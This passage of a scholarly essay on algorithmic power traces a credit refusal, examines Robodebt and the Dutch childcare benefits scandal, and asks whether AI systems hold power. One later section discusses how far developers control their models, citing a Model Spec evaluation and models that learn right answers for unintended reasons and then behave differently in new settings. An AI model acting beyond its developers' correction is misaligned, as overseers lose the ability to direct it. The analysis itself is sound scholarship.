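This can only motivate people who know that the feed is selective. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 did not know that an algorithm chose what they saw. Many had assumed that friends whose posts were missing had decided to exclude them. More people have probably heard of such algorithms since then. But these users had looked for a person behind their exclusion and blamed the wrong one, a mistake that tracing the connections could have prevented.

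### Tracing a refused loan

Consumer credit suits such tracing because a refusal depends on several organisations that have little contact with one another. Suppose a teacher applies to a bank for a $5,000 loan. Two years ago she disputed a final phone bill of $90, and the phone company reported it as unpaid. The scoring model lowers her score by 40 points for this, from 668 to 628, which puts her below the bank's minimum of 640.

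That threshold comes from a calculation. The bank earns $400 on a loan that the borrower repays, and loses $4,000 on average if the borrower defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, the bank breaks even when

*p* × 4,000 = (1 − *p*) × 400

so *p* is 400/4,400, or about 9.1 per cent. In the bank's records, about that share of borrowers with a score of 640 defaulted, against 10 per cent of those with a score of 628. If the bank could borrow more cheaply and earned $500 on each repaid loan, it would break even at 500/4,500, or 11.1 per cent. The teacher would then get her loan, although nothing about her had changed.

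| Link | What happened | Who or what could have made the outcome different |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The phone company reported the bill as unpaid | An employee who settled the dispute; a form with an entry for "disputed" |
| Credit bureau | It added the debt to her file | Staff who checked the debt; a rule that ignored debts under $100 |
| Model | It took off 40 points | Developers who chose other variables; past borrowers, whose defaults determined the penalty |
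| Threshold | The bank set it at 640 | The bank's credit committee; investors who charged the bank less interest |
| Clerk | He followed the system's recommendation | The clerk, if the bank allowed exceptions |
| Refusal | The letter mentioned only a low score | A letter that named the phone bill; the teacher, who could then have disputed it |

Someone looking for a single decision-maker would probably name the clerk or "the algorithm". Latour describes a sixteenth-century meat roaster in the French town of Beaune on which a little mechanical man seems to turn the spit, but a hidden heavy stone turns it. Similarly, if the bank does not allow exceptions, the clerk may seem to decide on the loan but has almost no influence over it.

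Dahl's test gave each of Abizadeh's three assassins a score of zero, because the other two were enough to kill the target. In the loan case, by contrast, the phone company, the developers and the credit committee could each have reversed the refusal alone, so each gets the full score of 1. These scores show that all three had power over the loan, but they can't be used to divide that power among them.

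But they have different kinds of power. The employee at the phone company could have helped the teacher without affecting anyone else. The developers and the credit committee could have helped her only by changing a rule for thousands of applicants, and they have never seen her file. So nobody both knows about her dispute and controls the rule that turned it into a refusal. The question of which of these links legally counts as "the decision" has already reached the courts.

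The tracing also finds causes that nobody chose, such as the missing entry on the phone company's form. Magee and Rossiter complain in *Researching Algorithmic Institutions* that scholars are fascinated by blockchains and high-frequency trading but pay less attention to the spreadsheets and twenty-year-old database software that help run most organisations. The model is the most sophisticated part of the teacher's case, and it may have worked perfectly.

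Latour (1999) describes a network as the summing-up of many interactions in one small place, by means of devices, forms and formulae. A credit score of 628 sums up years of payments and other people's judgements about them. The score matters only because banks rely on it. A single bank could stop using scores, but this may cost it too much money if it sells its loans to investors who expect scores.

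### People, things and those left out

Callon writes that the researchers had to "negotiate" with the scallops, and that the scallops later became "dissidents". Many readers find this absurd. Larvae that drift past a net are not breaking an agreement, as fishermen are when they raid a reserve that their delegates agreed on their behalf to protect.

Callon defends this vocabulary as a rule of method. If we explain the fishermen by their interests and the scallops by their biology, we decide in advance which differences matter, even though what happened depended on both. He claims only that his terms are as valid as any others. Latour goes further and denies that anyone can draw the line between human and nonhuman before investigating. Callon's more modest defence is better. The rule helps us look for causes, and we found the missing entry on the form by following it. It is much less useful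 once we have found them, because the teacher can demand reasons from the phone company but not from the form. Lazar could accept every row of the table and still reserve the word "power" for agents.

Winner raised a different complaint in 1993, in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He criticized the social constructivists, among whom he counted Latour and Callon, and who explain technologies by the negotiations among the groups that shape them. He objected that they study the groups that take part in these negotiations and neglect those that never get to, and that they explain how a technology came about but not how it then affects people's lives. Callon's study is open to this charge. He says that the three researchers' backgrounds and motives matter little at the start of the inquiry, and he does not ask which fishermen would have gained most from a restocked bay.

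The loan example has the same gap, because it starts with someone who applied. The table omits people who have no credit file and people who do not apply because they expect a refusal. We also cannot learn from one teacher's case whether disputed bills hurt poor applicants more often than rich ones. We would have to compare thousands of files. *What has become of critique* argues more generally that a theory which puts everything on one level is badly suited to studying social structures, and that a realist sociology could keep that theory's strengths while examining the centres of power more closely.

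Following connections can reveal exclusion. Latour noticed his grandmother at the door, and Bowker and Star paid special attention to people whom the categories did not fit. Structures also leave traces that a patient researcher can follow, such as the rules and insurance documents through which the Federal Housing Administration discriminated. But a researcher who follows connections will not necessarily look for people who have none, so Winner's complaint is still a valid warning about where to begin.

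Callon also refuses on principle to judge the people he studies, and his account would read much the same if the three researchers had been frauds. Winner did want to make moral judgments, and told Joerges, "I am not interested in theories, I am interested in moral issues." Tracing how a system works is compatible with judging it, as Lessig's book shows, because reformers have to know which parts of the system make a difference. But tracing does not show which differences are unjust, so Callon's account, like Foucault's, needs a standard such as Hayward's.

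Joerges thinks that a thing's effects come from the rights to use, control and alter it, and very seldom from its shape, so he suggests looking at who holds those rights. This is doubtful for the bridges, since a bus with permission to use the parkway would still hit them. His view fits the credit example better. If the law had required the phone company to settle the dispute before reporting the debt, the teacher would have applied with 668 points and got the loan under the same model and threshold.

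## Bureaucracy, rule by nobody and automated government

The clerk who turned down the teacher's loan was following a recommendation he could not change. Officials were in this position long before computers. The German sociologist Max Weber described organisations in which everyone applies rules somebody else made, and some later writers concluded that such an organisation could rule people without having a ruler.

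### The impersonal office

In *Economy and Society* (1922), Weber described modern bureaucracy as a hierarchy of offices. Each office has fixed duties, and a trained employee carries them out using written files and general rules. People obey the office, so they keep obeying when someone else takes it over. Weber thought a bureaucracy worked best when officials kept love, hatred and all other personal feelings out of their work. This protects applicants from an official who dislikes them, but it leaves less room for pity when a rule gives a cruel result.

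Weber held that a bureaucracy always has someone at the top who is not a bureaucrat, such as a monarch or an elected president, although this person often knows much less than the experts below. In a 1919 lecture, he divided responsibility between officials and politicians. Officials who object to an order should say so and then, if their superior insists, carry it out conscientiously, whereas politicians must answer personally for the policy. This division works only if officials voice their objections and politicians listen to them.

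In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt called bureaucracy rule by nobody and warned that this is still a form of rule. *On Violence* (1970) argues that it is the most tyrannical government of all by the traditional standard in political thought, which calls a government tyrannical if it does not have to account for what it does. People can at least address their complaints to a tyrant, but in a large system of bureaus there may be nobody to ask. Her argument is about accountability, so it does not imply that bureaucracies treat people worse than tyrants do.

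Arendt did not accept rule by nobody as an excuse. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, presented himself at his trial as a minor part of a machine. She replied that courts try people, and that a judge can ask a man who says he was a cog why he became one and stayed one. An inquiry that can read the files and question the staff may therefore identify responsible people whom the public could not.

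### From rule books to code

The sociologist A. Aneesh introduced the term *algocracy*, meaning rule by code, in *Virtual Migration* (2006), a study of programmers in India who worked for American companies. Aneesh contrasts it with bureaucracy, which coordinates people through offices and rules, and with markets, which do so through prices. In a bureaucracy, staff have to know the rules and a supervisor has to check that they follow them. Software can instead offer only one way to proceed. A form that accepts dates in only one format works without a supervisor, and even without the belief that someone may be watching, on which the panopticon relied. The idea is close to Lessig's point about code, but it highlights that officials lose the freedom to bend a rule.

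The philosopher John Danaher applied the term to government in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can take part in and understand the procedures behind them. Algorithms that even experts struggle to interpret make both harder, so relying on them threatens a government's legitimacy even if they give better results. Governments could keep people in charge of decisions, but might then lose the better results. They could instead make the systems easier to explain or give people tools to follow them. Danaher doubts that either response is enough. His argument will not persuade anyone who judges a benefits office only by whether it pays the right people the right amount.

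Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, compare machine learning, in which programs derive their rules from examples, with both bureaucracies and markets. Like a bureaucracy, it sorts people into categories and treats them accordingly, though the categories can be far narrower. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities". Like a market, it adjusts itself to what people do. A video app responds to skipped clips much as the price of bread responds when shoppers stop buying it.

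Farrell and Fourcade think the most important change is in how people can challenge decisions about them. Anyone with a map could see that American lenders were redlining Black neighbourhoods, and could organise against it. After Congress outlawed such discrimination in the 1970s, lenders turned to individual scores, and some newer models use signals as weak as the average battery level of a borrower's phone. Borrowers sorted this way, like the video app's late-night viewers, can hardly protest as a group because they do not know they are one. Farrell and Fourcade write that hierarchy has become less visible, but they do not conclude that nobody is in charge, because a company's business priorities still determine what its algorithms maximise.

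In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, calls what Arendt had described an *accountability sink*. An accountability sink replaces a person's decision with a rule, so that whoever hears your complaint can neither change the outcome nor pass the complaint on to someone who can. For example, in 1999, staff of the airline KLM in Amsterdam put 440 squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right import papers. The staff were following a government instruction, and nobody on the spot had the authority to make an exception. Davies proposes that people are accountable for a decision to the extent that they can change it.

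Accountability sinks are sometimes useful. An airline does not want its gate staff to negotiate with every passenger, and there is no point in bribing an official who cannot make exceptions. Accountability sinks become dangerous when they also keep bad news from the people who wrote the rules. This makes Arendt's claim easier to test, because we can check whether complaints reached anyone who could have acted on them, and what that person did.

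### Freedom from the official's mood

Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that software can make people freer because it has no will of its own. They start from the fact that laws do not apply themselves. Suppose the police may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". The phrase is vague, so courts often defer to the officer, who therefore decides whether you are searched. Pettit thinks officials can have such discretion without dominating anyone if people can contest their decisions, the officials deserve trust, citizens have equal influence over the law, and the law rests on reasons that everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even then you are at the officer's mercy in the street, and that the police often fail to earn trust.

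A camera that photographs every car passing a red light treats all drivers alike, they know the rule in advance, and none of them has to be polite to it. Sparks and Jayaram consider the objection that the camera carries out the will of whoever installed it. They answer that people are better off under a fixed public rule, even a master's rule, than under a master who decides case by case, because they can plan their lives and need not seek the master's favour. Sparks and Jayaram also require that elected representatives authorise the system, that it use only factors everybody can accept as relevant, and that there be a way to contest the results.

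The argument is convincing for traffic lights but weaker where officials need judgement to establish the facts, since an official who can make an exception can also correct a mistake. Australia uses the Integrated Assessment Tool, a computer program, to decide how much support older people get at home. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, assessors enter the data but cannot change the result, even if they think it clinically unacceptable, and the public has no meaningful explanation of how the program reaches it. The country's ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, wants the law changed so that assessors can correct such results. These older people no longer depend on an assessor's mood, but they also cannot benefit from the assessor's knowledge, and they still depend on whoever wrote the rules.

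### Robodebt

The Australian government ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Much of what we know about it comes from a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), whose overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings people on benefits declared with the figures their employers gave the tax office. If the two differed a lot, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016, the department instead sent 20,000 letters a week asking people to explain the difference online. Some had to account for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.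 If they did not reply, or merely confirmed the employer's figure, software spread the earnings evenly over the period the employer had named, which was often the whole tax year.

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and lives on benefits until the end of June. The Australian tax year begins in July and has 26 fortnights, so the software treats her as having earned

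$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000

in every one of them. By law, her benefit depends on what she actually earned in each fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, say the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What the software assumed | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
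| Benefit due on her real earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | Not claimed | $50 |

She seems to have received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a total of $5,850. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing her bill to $6,435, although she declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging would have worked if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, or if her employer had reported the exact dates of her job. But employers only had to report the tax year, and many people claim benefits because their earnings are irregular. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, adds in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students fare especially badly because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

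The argument for automation fails in the case of Robodebt. The scheme removed compliance officers' discretion, but they had been using it to find out what people had really earned. The rule that replaced them was fixed but not public, since the debt notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the sum. Anyone who knew about the averaging could have checked it on a pocket calculator, so the problem was not Danaher's main worry, software too complicated to understand.

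To the people who received the letters, the scheme must have seemed very much like rule by nobody, and it is a very good example of an accountability sink. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to force people to reply online. In the 2015 trials only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact, so the department could expect to use averaging on most of them. By late January 2017 it had used averaging on 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. Some of them appealed to a tribunal and won because averaging did not prove that they owed anything. The department then corrected the individual case and continued as before. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other people could not use them.

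However, the Royal Commission found that many people had known about the problem. In late 2014, lawyers and policy staff at a second department, Social Services, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015, officials told the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison agreed that they should develop the plan and work on the legislation. But the proposal that went to cabinet in March said that no legislation was necessary, and did not mention averaging. In 2017, after newspapers had reported the false debts and a young man's suicide, officials gave the ombudsman an untrue account of why the earlier legal advice no longer applied. In August 2018, a law firm advised that averaging was unlawful, but the department that had requested the advice left it as a draft. The government gave up in November 2019,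 after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, reached the same conclusion. The commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 serving and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It named two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) then investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services who were preparing the cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the ombudsman. The NACC found no corrupt conduct by Morrison, Campbell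 or the other two. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because some key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

In clearing Morrison, the NACC did not blame him for failing to notice that the proposal was misleading. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio in that year's budget. Ministers met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and worked mainly from summaries by the Department of Finance. The heads of departments had certified the proposals, and the NACC accepted that ministers had to rely on them. This may be fair to Morrison, but it means that the person who answers for a policy under Weber's scheme can approve an unlawful one without personal fault if the paperwork appears to be in order.

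The NACC also accepted that some officials honestly saw nothing new in the scheme. Compliance officers had occasionally used averaging as a last resort, after searching for better evidence and finding none. The new system also used it "as a last resort", but no officer had searched first. Officials could therefore use the same phrase for a completely different practice without lying.

The two inquiries disagree less than the headlines suggested. The NACC had to decide whether six people had been corrupt, and it agreed with many of the Royal Commission's findings of serious maladministration. It also quoted Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the first settlement with the victims in 2021. Murphy thought the flaw should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers, but he found little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to believe it was a "stuff-up"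 rather than a conspiracy. Lukes would still hold the people who made the mistake responsible, as he would the drug company, because they could easily have discovered the danger and several of them had the advice in their files.

The case also gives some support to Hayward's account. The Royal Commission thought that politicians of both main parties had for years encouraged the public to see people on benefits as a burden, although there was very little fraud. This may help explain why so many officials were willing to assume that people who did not answer a letter owed money. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about such structural causes.

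The scheme was supposed to save money, but the government has refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. It distributed about $112 million in compensation in 2022, and according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved another $475 million on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 claimants will share this sum.

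### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the software played a smaller part and the law a larger one. The government pays working parents an advance towards childcare costs, based on their estimated income, and settles the account later. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly demanded large sums back from tens of thousands of parents, often treating them as fraudsters.

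*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes the risk model that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013. The model learned from past applications which ones were likely to contain errors, and gave each new application a risk score. An official checked the applications with the highest scores, but did not learn why they had scored highly. Dutch citizenship was one of the factors, so a foreigner could get a higher score than a Dutch parent with the same income and the same childcare. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

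People lost money because of the rules applied after a high score, not because of the score itself. Suppose childcare costs a mother €11,000 a year, of which the state pays €10,000 and she pays €1,000. An official asks for proof, and she can show payments of only €800. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing, so she had to repay the entire €10,000 rather than a few hundred euros or a fifth of the benefit. If officials decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they could also refuse her a repayment plan she could afford.

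Many parents came under suspicion without being flagged by the risk model. A special anti-fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped the benefits of all their customers as a group. In 2014, for example, it stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. If the tax authority had dropped the model but kept the all-or-nothing rule, it would still have ruined the parents it happened to check. A proportionate rule would not have stopped the model from discriminating in choosing whom to check, but an honest mistake would have cost parents far less.

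The tax authority said that the law left it no choice. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, agreed until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reduce a benefit in proportion. Its judges later admitted that they had taken too long. Parliament had passed the law without a hardship clause, and many of its members had called for tougher enforcement after gangs from Bulgaria defrauded the benefits system. Each institution could blame another, which is close to Arendt's "rule by nobody", but each also had the power to stop the harsh enforcement.

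A parliamentary committee concluded as much in *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020), which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, the same month that prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. Rutte also led the next government. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), again blamed all three branches of the state. Arendt had warned in another context that where everyone is guilty, nobody is.

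But the files did contain warnings from named people. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that its treatment of the Eindhoven families had been wrong and that it should compensate them. Her superiors could have acted on the memo but did not. By February 2026, Palmen was the minister in charge of compensating the victims. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a statement on the Dutch government's website, quotes her in that role. Compared with Australia, the Dutch inquiries have put less of the blame on particular officials, partly because the courts had approved the reading of the law that caused much of the harm.

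Compensation has been slow, and some of it may have gone to the wrong people. About 69,000 people applied, and the government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, each of whom receives at least €30,000. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) says that around 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee to assess further losses, which would have taken another 15 years, so the government asked them to choose a faster route. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* summarises a court case about a family that had received more than €690,000. The government had assumed that the tax authority stopped the mother's benefit without warning, but records of the authority's letters showed that it had repeatedly asked her for proof. According to the newspaper NRC, thousands of other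 payments may rest on the same assumption.

Courts can hold the state responsible without finding a guilty official. On 25 November, a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of one victim, as reported in De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The tax authority had demanded, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. It could have foreseen what this would do to her family. The court treated the case as exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own cases. This is how Pettit would expect a group agent to answer for its acts, though taxpayers provide the money rather than the officials who ignored the warnings.

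Parents can still fall into debt when no risk model is used. The tax authority suspended its intensive checks in 2020 and began to restart them in stages in 2025. Yet Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026) reports 576,000 large repayment demands in 2024 across all Dutch income-related benefits. These demands arise because benefits are advanced on the basis of estimated income, and parents or other recipients who estimate too low must repay the excess. The government plans to pay childcare providers directly, so that parents would no longer receive an advance they might have to return.

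## Whether an AI system can itself hold power

Officials wrote the Robodebt rule themselves, whereas developers of a large language model choose the data and goals for its training, then run tests to find out what the trained model does. If nobody decided how a system would treat people, and nobody can reliably correct it, the system itself might hold the power.

### Lazar's three conditions

Dahl allowed only people and human groups in A's place. Lazar reserves the word "power" for agents, but thinks some of them could be machines. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar suggests that A very likely has power over B if:

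1. A can substantially affect B;
2. A could have done otherwise;
3. no other agent effectively controls A.

A can affect B by making B's life go better or worse, by changing B's options, or by changing what B believes or wants. Software that helps allocate visas makes applicants' lives go better or worse, a chatbot's refusal removes an option, and a search engine influences beliefs.

The second condition rules out things like speed bumps, which affect drivers but cannot act otherwise. It is harder to apply to computers, because a program with the same input and the same random numbers will always produce the same output. But human choices may also have sufficient physical causes, and many philosophers think people can still act otherwise in the sense that matters. On their view, it is enough that people have several options and would choose differently if they had different beliefs or aims.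 A chess program that moves its bishop could have moved its rook in much the same sense.

The third condition separates a power-holder from a tool. The bank's device for disabling cars has a large effect on borrowers, but it follows a fixed rule and the bank can switch it off, so the power is the bank's. Lazar thinks a system may itself hold power if it has learned its behaviour from data and works too fast, and on too large a scale, for its makers to control.

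These conditions concern what A can do and whether anyone can stop it, which we can find out without knowing whether A is conscious. They also don't require A to be a *moral agent*, one that can recognise moral reasons and deserve blame. So someone can think a chatbot has power over its users without thinking that it can suffer or that it has rights.

### Companies as a precedent

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares AI systems with companies and states, which we already accept as agents even though they are not human beings. List calls something an *intentional agent* if it has states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and the ability to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of what it represents. A driverless car plausibly qualifies because it can register a lorry ahead, has the goal of reaching its destination without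 a collision, and can brake to avoid one.

List argues that a sentence like "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" is about the firm itself and not just its managers, because economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. If our best explanations need something, we have a provisional reason to think it is real. We have no such reason to think the pedestrians on a street form an agent, since treating them as one explains nothing. List applies a similar test, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to machines. We predict a volcano from physics, but the easiest way to predict what a good chess program will do is to ask which move would help it win.

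This gives the neorepublicans a way to deal with Blunt's automata, which kept enforcing a dead legislator's rules. List and Pettit's 2011 book on group agents uses a robot as its opening example of an agent. Pettit could therefore say that the automata dominate the legislator's subjects, provided the automata pursue goals flexibly enough to be agents. He could not say that city gates locked by a timer dominate the city's residents, although the residents might be just as badly off.

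Agency also comes in degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards the light has a little agency, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. People still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, which choose only the steps towards them. But Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn, and that it sometimes has to avoid an accident before it could consult anyone. On this account, customers want to give up some control, because that is part of what makes an agent useful.

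List treats moral agency as a further step. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if developers have built them to act as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral machines is too onerous, because they are technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

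### A fourth actor in society?

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further than Lazar. They propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, whereas policymakers discuss AI as if it were a tool. In their view, lawmakers are caught in an "analogy trap" because they keep classifying AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and each label brings in different rules. Similarly, American authorities treat digital currencies as property for tax purposes and as commodities, and treat some as securities too.

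They say their claim is about what AI systems do in society, so it does not depend on whether these systems are persons or conscious. They map five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) among the four actors and want institutions in which each actor checks the others, as the branches of a government do.

The examples in *The Digital Gorilla* do not establish that AI systems hold power of their own. The paper mentions systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and select what people read with hardly any human involvement. But a credit committee that never sees an individual applicant's file can still change the threshold for every applicant. The paper also cites Lukes to support its claim that AI systems wield power in their own right, although Lukes looked for power in order to hold someone responsible.

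It is also unclear who the fourth actor is. A state or a company has some procedure for making decisions, while the ranking systems of two rival platforms share no aims and have much closer ties to their owners than to each other. The proposal may still help lawmakers notice gaps between existing laws, but a company could avoid blame by pointing to the fourth actor. Lukes objected to blaming structures for the same reason.

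### The reply that the system is a tool

Those who think power always belongs to a person or an organised body can reply that an AI system is just a complicated tool, and that its owner holds the power. Muldoon and Raekstad said this about delivery apps. Lazar's position is not entirely consistent. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, he writes that a person's relations with a bot are still reducible to relations with the people who design or deploy it. He says generative AI may change this, but "we are not there yet". However, in *Automatic Authorities* he gives ChatGPT and Claude as "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users.

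We think a person can have power while under someone else's control, but the tool reply assumes that an AI system has no power if its owner has power over us through it. A police officer is controlled by her superiors but still has power over a driver she has stopped, to the extent that they leave decisions to her or cannot check what she does. Lazar's three conditions allow for this, since he offers them as enough for power and does not say that all three are necessary. A chatbot may likewise have power even if its developer controls most of what it does.

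So the dispute is mainly about how much effective control developers have, that is, how far they can foresee, direct and correct what their systems do.

### What OpenAI can specify

Since 2024, OpenAI has published the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its core as a "chain of command" for instructions that conflict. OpenAI's hard rules come first, and neither users nor developers can override them. Everything else is a default. A user can have the model insult him for fun, because the policy against abuse is a default, but no user is supposed to get help making a bomb. OpenAI adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. As OpenAI describes it, a model resembles Weber's official, who carries out a policy that someone else has to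 answer for.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. They used 596 short conversations, each testing one clause. In one, a developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three to choose from; the model should write only one. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the tested models, graded every reply, including its own, five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent.

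These results suggest that OpenAI can steer its models and has become better at it, although some of the improvement arises because the older models learned from earlier versions of the Spec. But with a pass rate of 87 per cent, the model still failed in nearly 80 of 596 conversations, which were everyday requests with no attempt to trick it. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or frequency. They also left out tasks in which a model acts as an agent, where a failure could do more harm.

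OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind the latest version, may accidentally teach something that conflicts with the Spec, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new setting. The time lag is compatible with the idea that OpenAI is in control, since OpenAI can retrain the model. The other three reasons mean that OpenAI cannot fully predict how its models will behave.

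In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the Spec. If a user asks for help comparing job offers and has previously mentioned that she likes predictable hours, the model may take this into account, but it should tell her so and let her correct it.

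OpenAI's revised Model Spec includes explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. But users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects, which had been a hard rule.

OpenAI can rewrite its instructions to every model at once, which no ministry can do with its staff. But the new instructions leave more to the model's judgement. Sparks and Jayaram argued that software could free people from the discretion of officials because it has no will of its own. That argument is much weaker for a model whose developers have deliberately given it discretion to work out what people want and what would harm them.

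### What happens when people change a feed

Feeds are easier to study, because researchers can change one and measure the effect on its readers. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta switched some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranking to a chronological feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports the same null result for two related experiments, in which researchers showed people fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources.

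Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed how many hostile political posts people saw on X, formerly Twitter, without the platform's help. They recruited 1,256 users, who installed a browser extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. After that, whenever someone in a treatment group opened the feed, a language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. In one experiment the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in another it added more of them.

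Participants rated their feelings towards the other party before and after the experiment, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with control groups whose feeds stayed the same, people who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 points warmer, and people who saw more became 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party take about three years to change this much. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so the altered feeds changed people's feelings without most of them noticing the alteration.

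In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's own algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on policy and current events. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 10 points.

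In Dahl's notation that is an *M* of 0.055, eleven times the value in the invented election, although it concerns an opinion and not a vote. The algorithm did not detectably change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. Piccardi and colleagues did find a change in those feelings, but the two results are compatible because their experiment singled out hostile posts, while this one changed the whole feed. One of the researchers told PsyPost, in *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, that effects of this size are small by the usual conventions but had appeared after only seven weeks.

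These studies strengthen Aytac's claim that platforms have real influence over citizens, and they show that people can direct a feed, even outsiders using a browser extension. Correcting the effects is harder. When Gauthier and colleagues switched users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, the users' opinions did not change back. The algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off. This may also explain why the Meta experiment, which only turned the algorithm off, found no effect.

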